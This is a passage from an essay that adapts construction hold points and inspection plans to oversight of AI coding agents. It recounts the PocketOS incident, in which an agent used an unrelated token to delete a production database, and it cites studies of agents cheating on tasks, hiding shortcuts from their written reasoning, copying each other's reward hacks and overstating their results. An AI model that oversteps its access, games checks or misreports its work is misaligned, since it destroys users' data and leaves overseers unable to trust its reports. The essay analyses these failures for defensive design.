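The session's fallback is more questionable. Under ISO's rules, bad results lead to stricter inspection, but here they shift the checking from the classifier to a person, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. A user who knows something has gone wrong will probably be more alert than those testers, and only the user can settle what the request meant. But Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether the fallback also reactivates the user's broad allow-rules. If it does, some commands would run unchecked just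 after the classifier had repeatedly raised alarms. For serious work, an operator could instead copy ISO's last step and halt the run until someone has found the cause.

### A ladder from hold to surveillance

An operator could combine these rules into a series of levels and move each kind of step through them separately. The version below is an untested proposal. It goes further than clause 6.6, which keeps hold points in place however good the record is.

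| Stage | What happens | Conditions for entry | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The agent waits for a release | Every new kind of step starts here | Approval to move to witness |
| Witness | The harness notifies a named person and proceeds if nobody objects within a fixed period; someone checks every result afterwards | More than 3 × (L − r) / c clean reviews; reviewers who catch planted errors; a tested way to undo the step; approval | Upwards: 50 correct results in a row and approval. Downwards: any fault, or a change that voids the record |
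| Surveillance | The agent proceeds at once; someone checks a random tenth of the results | 50 correct results in a row at the witness stage; approval | An ordinary fault returns the step to witness; a serious one, or a change that voids the record, returns it to hold |

Removing a stop requires a written proposal that names the kind of step, the model version and the evidence. Someone other than the agent's user should decide on the proposal, preferably someone who gains nothing from faster work. The harness should restore stops automatically, because a person with a deadline will be tempted to dismiss a fault as a one-off.

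An ordinary fault under surveillance leads back to witness rather than hold because repeating the hold stage would cost too much. Since n is 3 × (L − r) / c, the reviews needed to leave the hold stage cost about 3 × (L − r) in total, or roughly three times the loss from one failure. That cost is reasonable for a new agent or after a serious fault, but repeating the reviews after every minor error, such as a wrong postcode, would cost more than the errors themselves.

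A deletion with a tested restore could leave the hold stage after about 70 clean reviews, but one without a backup stays there permanently because an objection during or after the witness period can't bring the data back. Permanent holds need not cause constant interruptions, since only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. Claude estimated that figure from individual calls, so it may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

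Surveillance never falls to zero, because an agent that nobody checks can get worse without anyone noticing. If reviewers check a fraction f of the results and catch a share d of the faults in those results, the expected number of faults up to and including the first one they catch is 1 / (f × d). If they check one result in ten, that is ten faults when they catch every fault in the results they check, and twenty when they catch half. For deletions that cost $500 each to fix, the operator should expect to lose $5,000 to $10,000 before a caught fault leads to a stricter stop. An operator who can't afford that should check a larger share of the results or leave the step at witness.

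## An inspection and test plan for a database migration by an agent

Suppose a company stores records for 41,200 customers in one database table, where each row holds a billing address and sometimes a delivery address. It wants an agent to move the addresses into a separate table so that each customer can have several. The move changes the schema, which defines the database's tables and columns, while the company is still taking orders.

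The company and numbers in the example plan below are invented. The administrator runs the company's databases, and the sales manager is responsible for the customer records.

| Step | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Kind of point | Releasing authority | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the schema | List includes every table and the programs that use it | Harness log of queries | Surveillance | None | None | Agent continues |
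| 2. Draft the migration plan | Every old column has a destination; each destructive operation has a label | Plan file | Review point | None; administrator comments | 1 business day | Agent continues, on copies only |
| 3. Take a backup | Complete copy with another provider, where the agent can't delete it | Backup program's record | Surveillance | None | None | Agent continues |
| 4. Test a restore | Row counts match those at the time of the backup; restore takes under 2 hours | Restore program's output | Hold point | A checking program the agent can't edit | 4 hours | Work stays stopped; administrator gets an alert |
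| 5. Rehearse on a copy | Every address survives; the run takes under 20 minutes | Test output and counts | Witness point | None; administrator may object | 4 working hours | Agent may request step 6 |
| 6. Migrate production | Same script as in the rehearsal; restore test less than a day old | Records of steps 2, 4 and 5 | Hold point | Administrator for the method; sales manager for the data and the hour | 1 business day to answer; release lasts one night | No migration |
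| 7. Verify counts and queries | Counts match; 20 standard queries give the same answers as before | Query output | Witness point | None; administrator may object | 30 minutes | Orders resume if every check passed |
| 8. Run old and new tables side by side | Daily comparison finds no difference | Comparison log | Surveillance | None | 30 days | Both tables stay in use |
| 9. Delete the old data | 30 days without a difference; no program still reads the old tables | List of tables with row counts and last use | Hold point | Administrator and sales manager | 10 business days | Old data stays |

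### Why only three steps are holds

Step 6 is the first that can hurt customers. Restoring the backup would lose every order placed since it was made and close the shop for up to two hours, and it couldn't bring back a parcel sent to the wrong address. The tested restore therefore weakens the case for a stop less than it usually would under the placement formula.

Step 9 removes the easiest way to undo the migration. The request has to list exactly what will be deleted, because a person who sees only the command may misjudge it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) describes such a case from February 2026. An agent was removing duplicate cloud resources and said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in a record kept by the setup tool Terraform. The developer thought the record contained only the duplicates and let the agent run the command. But the agent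 had replaced the record with an older one that included the production system, so the command deleted a course platform's database with two and a half years of student work. It also deleted the automated backups, and Amazon's support staff needed 24 hours to restore the data. A list that included the production database would have given the developer a reason to refuse.

The hold at step 4 takes almost no human time because a program can do the checks. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the database hosting company Railway, recommends restoring a backup into a scratch database, comparing row counts with production and checking a few recent rows. It also recommends noting how long the restore took and how old the backup was. The guide's query returns estimated row counts, so an exact comparison needs a full count. After the February deletion, alexeyondata set up a program to restore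 the latest backup every night and run a simple query on it.

The other steps don't need a hold. A bad migration plan wastes a few hours of work on copies, and the administrator can still reject it at step 6. The rehearsal can't affect customers either, so it can be a witness point. Step 7 is a witness point because the shop stays closed while the agent waits. The agent may go ahead without the administrator only because the company's software then writes each change to both sets of tables for 30 days, so an administrator who objects late can switch back without losing new orders.

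These classifications also assume that the agent can't change production before step 6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), on July 28, 2026, a coding agent ran a command that compares two versions of a schema, which would belong to step 2. The command needed a disposable database to work in, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, and it dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. For steps 1 to 5, the agent should therefore have read-only access to production and write access only to copies.

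### One refusal

The agent finishes the rehearsal and asks to migrate production. It reports that the old and new tables each hold 58,182 addresses. Before answering, the administrator runs a separate count of the old table and finds 41,200 billing addresses and 17,350 delivery addresses. The total is 58,550, so the new table is 368 addresses short.

For 368 customers, the billing and delivery addresses are identical. The agent's script dropped the second as a duplicate, and its check removed duplicates from both sides before counting, so the totals agreed. Spot checks would probably have missed this. If the administrator had opened 20 customer records at random, the chance of seeing one of the 368 would have been about 16 percent.

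The administrator refuses the release and opens a non-conformance report:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Work lot | Rehearsal of the address migration, third version of the script |
| Requirement | Step 5: every address survives |
| Fault | 368 of 17,350 delivery addresses missing |
| Cause | Script and check both treated identical addresses as duplicates |
| Proposed remedy | Rework: correct the script, make a fresh copy and rehearse again |
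| Prevention | Count billing and delivery addresses separately, with the administrator's query |
| Releases needed | Administrator approves the remedy, then the new rehearsal |

The agent could have proposed accepting the fault as it is, since all the addresses are still known. The sales manager would have to decide that, and in this example has a good reason to refuse. The company's order software treats a customer with no delivery address as one who collects goods in person, so 368 customers would have waited for parcels that never left the warehouse.

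Work stops until the administrator approves the remedy. The agent then rehearses again, finds 58,550 addresses on both sides, and makes a new request for step 6. The delay is perhaps a day. The company should also correct its criterion, because "every address survives" could be read in two ways.

### The PocketOS deletion

All of this assumes that the agent reaches the steps in the table and asks when it should. On April 24, 2026, an agent did neither. It deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted its data. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

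1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
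4. It sent Railway a single request. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was watching and then started getting texts because systems were going down. Aquino also reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

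When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The shared name makes this plausible, but a model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it isn't a reliable record of what led to the action. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no software enforced this.

*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026, Euronews) reported that PocketOS was disrupted for more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

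### Where the accounts differ

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on the main point, that the agent found a powerful token and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when people deleted them through the dashboard, but not when they were deleted through the API.

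Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says it was restored "apparently in full". Crane's first account was probably accurate about what he could reach at the time.

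They also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, though the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* does describe project tokens that work in only one environment. But Crane seems to have been right that tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token, and another user answered that Railway had none.

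The recovery time depends on whether it is measured from the deletion or from Railway's contact with Crane. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane gave the same figure and said that the chief executive had acted the moment he found out. In the original post, however, Crane quoted a reply that the chief executive apparently sent soon after the deletion, and complained that Railway still had no answer more than 30 hours later. Leib dates the news of the recovery to Sunday and Farrant dates it to Monday.

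Railway has since changed the API to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026), and it now delays deleting the backups too. The danger wasn't specific to agents. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

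### Stops on planned steps and gates on resources

Suppose PocketOS had been following the nine-step plan, and the credential had failed during the rehearsal at step 5. No step in the plan deletes a storage volume. The next hold point is at step 6, where the harness waits for the agent to ask to migrate production. The agent would have deleted the production data without reaching that step, so the hold would not have stopped it.

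A stop on a planned step works only if the agent follows the plan. A gate on a resource applies to anyone who tries to change that resource, by any route and for any reason. PocketOS needed the second kind, or something that made the deletion harmless:

| Measure | Effect at PocketOS | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hold points on planned steps | None | Every unplanned action |
| Token that works only in staging | Railway refuses to delete the production volume | Staging data; other tokens the agent may find |
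| 48-hour delay before deletion | Crane restores the volume soon after the first complaints | Other ways to destroy data; a loss that nobody notices in time |
| Nightly backup with another provider | PocketOS loses up to a day of bookings, not three months | An outage during the restore |
| Approval at Railway, through a channel the agent can't use | Volume stays until a person approves | A careless approval |

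Limiting the token is probably the easiest of these, but the environment it is limited to has to suit the job. PocketOS used its token to manage domains. If those domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production would apparently still have allowed the deletion, because Railway couldn't limit it to domain changes. The safer rule is to keep production tokens off any machine where an agent can read the files. A read-only database login would have prevented the July accident but not this one, because the agent bypassed the database and deleted the storage underneath it.

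The delay would have worked well at PocketOS, where the failure was obvious within minutes. It wouldn't protect a table that the company opens once a quarter, so step 9 comes after 30 days of comparison. The delay also covers only one way of losing data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume and was told that deleting a volume, which has the 48-hour grace period, is different from wiping it.

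An unclear message can lead someone to try a permanent action after a recoverable one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept deleting the same volume because Railway reported success but still listed it during its 48-hour waiting period. An agent in that position might decide that deletion doesn't work and try wiping the volume.

Customers can't rely on the off-site copies that rescued PocketOS either. After losing data, docrocket-mad asked for one in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. According to Railway's guide, only customers' own off-site copies survive the deletion of a volume.

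An approval gate at Railway could have prevented the outage if the person who received the request had refused it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, but an agent could complete one of his suggestions, typing the volume's name. A message to a phone is better, as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages. The wording of the request also matters, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. Since both volumes had the same name, a request to delete a volume with that name would have looked normal for a staging task. The request should have identified the volume as a production volume in use by a live booking system.

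### What the plan still contributes

Steps 3 and 4 would have helped PocketOS, because they put a tested backup where the agent can't delete it. But nobody would write a nine-step plan for a routine task in staging. A company should therefore always keep such backups, and the plan should only confirm that a recent one works.

If the plan also names the databases, tokens and outside services for each step, the harness can block everything else. During a rehearsal, the agent needs to reach the copy and the test programs, but not the hosting company's API. A network rule that allowed only the listed addresses would have stopped the PocketOS request, even though nobody had thought of volume deletion as a risk. However, the agent will sometimes need something the plan's author forgot, and then a person has to extend the list.

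The credential error was an early warning. A plan can treat any failed login as a non-conformance, which would require the harness to pause the run and prompt the administrator for the right credential. This rule would have stopped the agent at PocketOS before it looked for a token. The harness has to detect the error and enforce the rule itself, since PocketOS had already tried written instructions.

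Finally, releasing a hold point can give the agent access it didn't have before. When the administrator and the sales manager release step 6, a separate program could issue a login that can change the production tables and expires after one night. Until then, the agent has no login that would let it skip the step. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a stricter design that the database toolmaker Prisma was planning in July. The agent would only request a migration, and Prisma's service would back up the database and make the change, so neither the agent nor the developer would need permission to alter production. Prisma's current tool won't run a migration if the database isn't in the exact state the migration was written for. These controls work only if the agent has no other way to access the production database, so before step 1 someone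 has to search the agent's machine for old tokens and revoke them.

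## Where the comparison with construction breaks down

The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database without reaching a hold point because it took a step that nobody had planned. Such unplanned steps are the most damaging of seven differences between an agent and a building crew. The table ranks the differences by how much of the construction template each one would disable if the template were left unchanged.

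| Rank | Difference | What the template loses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents choose their steps as they go | Stops placed by step | Good, but mostly from outside the ITP |
| 2 | Many outputs have no measurable criterion | The check itself, for those outputs | Partial |
| 3 | Inspection can change what agents report | The worker's own evidence | Good, if the harness collects the evidence |
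| 4 | Copies of one model share errors | Much of the value of a clean record | Partial |
| 5 | Agents work fast and in parallel | Notice periods | Good for work that isn't urgent |
| 6 | Agents carry no financial risk | The worker's reason to take care | Good where a firm is liable |
| 7 | Much digital work is reversible | Stops that an agent doesn't need | None needed |

If the order were based only on the damage left after repairs, the missing criterion would come first. A company can compensate for most unplanned steps by controlling what the agent can access, but it has no way to give a strategy memo the equivalent of a construction drawing.

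### Steps that nobody planned

An inspection and test plan can list its hold points in advance because the order of building work is mostly fixed. Unexpected ground conditions and design changes sometimes disrupt the plan, but the crew is then supposed to wait for a revised drawing, and someone can add a hold point before work resumes.

An agent makes a new choice after every tool call. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every permission an agent will need for a task, because new sub-goals appear and outside conditions change during the task. Some permissions also depend on facts that a simple rule can't account for. Their example is a command to delete every file ending in ".tmp" in a project folder, which is harmless unless somebody keeps work in those files.

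Agents may also improvise when they can't complete a task in the expected way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case. A configuration mistake had made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to pass. The model kept trying, went outside the scope of the test and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but a plan made beforehand would not have included that step.

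Gates on resources fix much of this, as they would have at PocketOS. The harness can also compare each tool call with the approved plan and treat a call outside it as a request to change the plan, which gives the reviewer one new row to consider. Building sites similarly require a permit to work before a crew welds or digs near a gas main, regardless of the schedule. But these permits are part of site safety, so someone who copied only the quality plan would miss them.

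Somebody still has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model produced about 71 percent of the rules needed. The effect of the missing 29 percent depends on the default. If the harness allows everything that no rule forbids, a missing rule lets a dangerous action through. If it blocks everything that no rule allows, a missing rule causes an unnecessary but safe stop. Defaults differ widely between products. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, while Aider, another coding agent, has no sandbox.

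For an open-ended task, such as finding out why a website is slow, the approved plan may be little more than a list of what the agent is allowed to read. The order of the rows then adds almost no control beyond the limits on access.

### Work without a drawing

An inspector can measure the gap between two bars and compare it with the drawing. The database migration had similar criteria, such as equal row counts. But if a company asks an agent whether to start selling in Brazil, a reviewer can check the report's arithmetic but has to form an opinion on its conclusion, and another reviewer may disagree.

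Agents also seem to be less reliable on this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that agents made critical errors on tasks where progress is hard to measure, justified doing easier versions of those tasks, and overstated what they had achieved. So p, the chance of an error, is probably high on the same tasks where d, the chance of finding it, is low.

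Even an exact criterion can measure the wrong thing. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with definite answers. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they properly solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks. If a reviewer had released every run with the right answer, more than a third of the released runs would have involved cheating.

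A steel inspector has less of this problem, because the client wants the bars in the right place and doesn't much care how they got there. When the method also matters, the nuclear rule on monitoring the process is a better model than the footing inspection.

Agents can recover some of the missing criteria before the run by asking clarifying questions. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask such questions raised task success by up to 74 percent. Parts of a vague output can also become measurable. If every figure in the Brazil report links to its source, a program can check that the source contains the figure.

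Bricklayers often build a small sample panel for the architect to approve, and everyone then judges the finished wall's appearance against it. A user could likewise approve one section of a long report before the agent writes the rest. The sample would settle the style and level of detail, but not whether Brazil is a good idea. For that, the plan can only mark the criterion as a judgement and name the person who will make it, as Waypoint does. The release then records an informed opinion, and a run of favourable opinions is weaker evidence for removing a stop than a run of matching counts.

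### Can the agent's evidence be trusted?

In South Australia, the contractor measures the cage before the client's engineer arrives. If the engineer can't rely on those measurements, the procedure loses its first check. Contractors sometimes falsify their evidence, as the panel supplier for Washington's Silver Line did. How often AI agents do something comparable depends heavily on the model.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

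| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are five of the 20 models tested. A report of "task complete" from the last one deserves far less trust than the same report from the first. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, a company could expect an agent to cheat in about four of 500 runs. The rate in a company's own work may be higher or lower, depending on how often the tasks offer a shortcut.

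Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge "cheating", a term it uses without implying an intent to deceive. The models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent's statement that it followed the plan is therefore much weaker evidence than a contractor's signed test sheet, which at least exposes someone to prosecution if it is false.

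The model's written reasoning looks like a better source, because it often mentions a shortcut before the model takes one. Google's experience shows how this evidence can deteriorate. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The figures come from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

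| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. This was a small experiment and not part of any production model, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

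A contractor that loses money for every fault it reports has a motive to report fewer. An agent can face similar pressure, but it comes from training or from the people who run the agent, because tightening its inspection again doesn't normally change the model. A developer who keeps rewording the instructions until the agent stops admitting faults may have left the faults in place. An operator should therefore never count an agent's own admissions when deciding how much autonomy it has earned. An admission is still a good reason to look more closely, but the lack of one doesn't show that the work is sound.

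Independent logs solve most of this problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging, but the collection might be missing cases in which an agent did erase the evidence. Someone also has to examine the logs. AISI uses an automated monitor and manual review, and warns that both may become less effective as models improve.

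### Fifty copies of the same crew

Different construction crews tend to misread different drawings, but copies of one model with the same instructions may all misread the same sentence. Suppose 50 agents each convert one department's files, and each has a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding the job. If their errors are independent, on average one department's files will be bad, and all 50 almost certainly won't be. If the agents all misunderstand the job or none do, there is a 98 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 2 percent chance that every department's files are bad. The average is the same, but a company that can easily repair one department's files may be unable to repair all 50 at once.

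As with repeated batches, it helps to check the first agent's work before the other 49 start. Correcting copies is also easier than correcting construction crews, because one change to the instructions reaches every copy, whereas a site manager has to brief each crew. But the early check is only a partial fix, because the first department's files may not contain the unusual case that causes trouble in the thirtieth.

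Agents can also learn to cheat from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

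Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, as 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In construction, a non-conformance report about a badly tied cage is supposed to prevent a repeat by showing the foreman what to avoid, but an agent that reads a rejected solution may copy it.

The operator should therefore keep rejected work where people and checking programs can read it but other agents can't, and tell those agents only what the requirement is. Starting fresh agents is probably also safer than moving agents that have seen the cheat to another job. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

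Separating agents seems to limit cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. An operator who limits which agents can read each other's submissions loses some of the benefit of teamwork but gives faults fewer ways to spread.

### A day's notice for twenty minutes' work

Waiting one business day at a hold point adds little time to a footing that takes weeks to build. But an agent might finish a whole task in 20 minutes, and three hold points with a day's notice each would stretch that to three days.

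Running agents in parallel can also produce more requests than reviewers can handle. If 50 agents each reach a hold point every half hour, they produce 100 requests an hour. At three minutes per request, five reviewers would have to work without a break, and the queue would soon resemble the one at Gateway 2.

Waiting is much cheaper for an agent than for a construction crew. A crew and its concrete trucks cost money while they stand idle, but a saved task costs almost nothing. The main drawback is that the result arrives late. A company can easily wait a day to migrate a database, but not to restart a failed server.

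For ordinary work, the solution is to request approval less often and give reviewers advance notice. If the 50 agents are doing the same job, one person can approve a single plan for all of them. Since the plan lists its hold points, the harness can also forecast when requests will arrive, much as South Australian contractors send a schedule of the next two weeks' inspections.

Suppose these changes reduce the requests to one per agent every four hours, or 12.5 an hour in total. One reviewer is then busy 62.5 percent of the time, and the average wait is about five minutes by the earlier queue formula. But this holds only if a request still takes three minutes to review. Larger requests may take longer, and at five minutes each the reviewer could not keep up.

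Urgent work needs a different arrangement. The operator can approve a short list of reversible actions beforehand, such as restarting a server, and keep someone on call for the rest. The operator gives up advance notice, but actions outside the list still need a release.

### A worker with nothing to lose

A contractor that may have to tear out its own work has a reason to be careful. Making the deploying firm liable for an AI agent's work gives the firm that reason, but the agent does the work.

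The firm's main decisions are about backups, access and which model to use. A firm that has to pay for lost data will want to test that it can restore its backups, but if the customer bears the loss, the firm saves money by skipping the test. A small firm may not be able to cover a very large loss, so its customers could require insurance, as building clients often do, or limit the agent to data that the firm could afford to replace.

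Warning the agent itself against cheating has some effect. Kouremetis listed the prohibited behaviour in the instructions and threatened automatic failure for cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four of the 22 models cheated more. Adding such a threat takes little enough effort to be worth testing on the model in question, but it can't replace a gate.

### Work that can be copied and restored

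Reversibility ranks last because it reduces the number of hold points without undermining those that remain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to rate how much harm each complaint describes.

| Harm | Share of 3,607 reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
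| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five of these reports described no lasting loss, though nobody has verified them and people who post about an incident aren't a random sample of users. An operator who used hold points the way builders do would stop the agent before many steps that a restore could undo.

Some agent actions are harder to undo than a concrete pour. A crew can break out a bad footing if the client pays for it, but nobody can make an outsider forget a leaked customer list. For some actions, a delay can leave time to cancel. A mail program can hold each message for an hour before sending it, and a company can schedule a payment for the next day. A witness point can work in these cases because a reviewer can still object before the action takes effect. Where no delay is possible, the agent still needs a hold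 point.

### Does the comparison do more harm than good?

A critic could accept all of these repairs and still want to drop the comparison, because the name "hold point" suggests that a qualified engineer measures the work and checks it against a drawing. At most approval gates, a busy user just clicks a button, so an operator who trusts the name may skip better protection.

When a deletion has no backup, stopping for review prevents only a small part of the expected loss if the reviewers do no better than Anthropic's testers. An operator who relies on that review instead of setting up a tested restore would be better off without the review.

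The critic also complains that people switch stops off. Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to browser warnings about insecure connections, which users dismiss more than 90 percent of the time. In the OpenClaw posts that Ma and colleagues studied, users mostly reported getting what they valued from the agent's results, but not from supervising it. People may be more inclined to write about supervision when it annoys them, but many Claude Code users have also removed their permission prompts.

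A user who switches off all prompts loses the useful ones along with the rest. Suppose the existing stops save each user an average of D dollars a month, and a new one would save a further x. The new stop does more harm than good if the share of users who respond by switching everything off exceeds

**x / (D + x)**

If D is $500 and x is $25, that share is about 5 percent. So a stop can pass the cost test for its own step and still leave users worse off.

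The best reply is that builders have had both problems for decades and don't rely on hold points alone. The South Australian contract guards against false assurance by keeping the contractor responsible after a release, and ASTM's sampling practice does so by having someone recheck items that inspectors have already passed. Planted errors can test an agent's reviewers in the same way.

A contractor can't switch off a hold point. Only the client can release it or delegate the release, and a contractor that wants fewer tests has to apply with evidence. Clients also keep hold points for a small part of the work and use witness points or surveillance for much of the rest. MoDOT's list for road and bridge jobs has thirty entries, while a coding agent that asks about every command can produce that many prompts from a single request. On this view, the critic is describing what happens when developers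 copy hold points without the rules that make them bearable.

The reply is convincing about how to design a system, but less so about how people will run it. Hung Hom had hold points, a supervision plan and an outside monitor, and crews still covered bad joints. The remedies also depend on having a client and a contractor with different interests. A company can imitate that by having an administrator lock the settings so that the agent's users can't change them, but a programmer working alone has nobody else to control them. The critic is probably right about most prompts in that programmer's case, and an evening spent on backups and narrower access would do more good than another approval gate.
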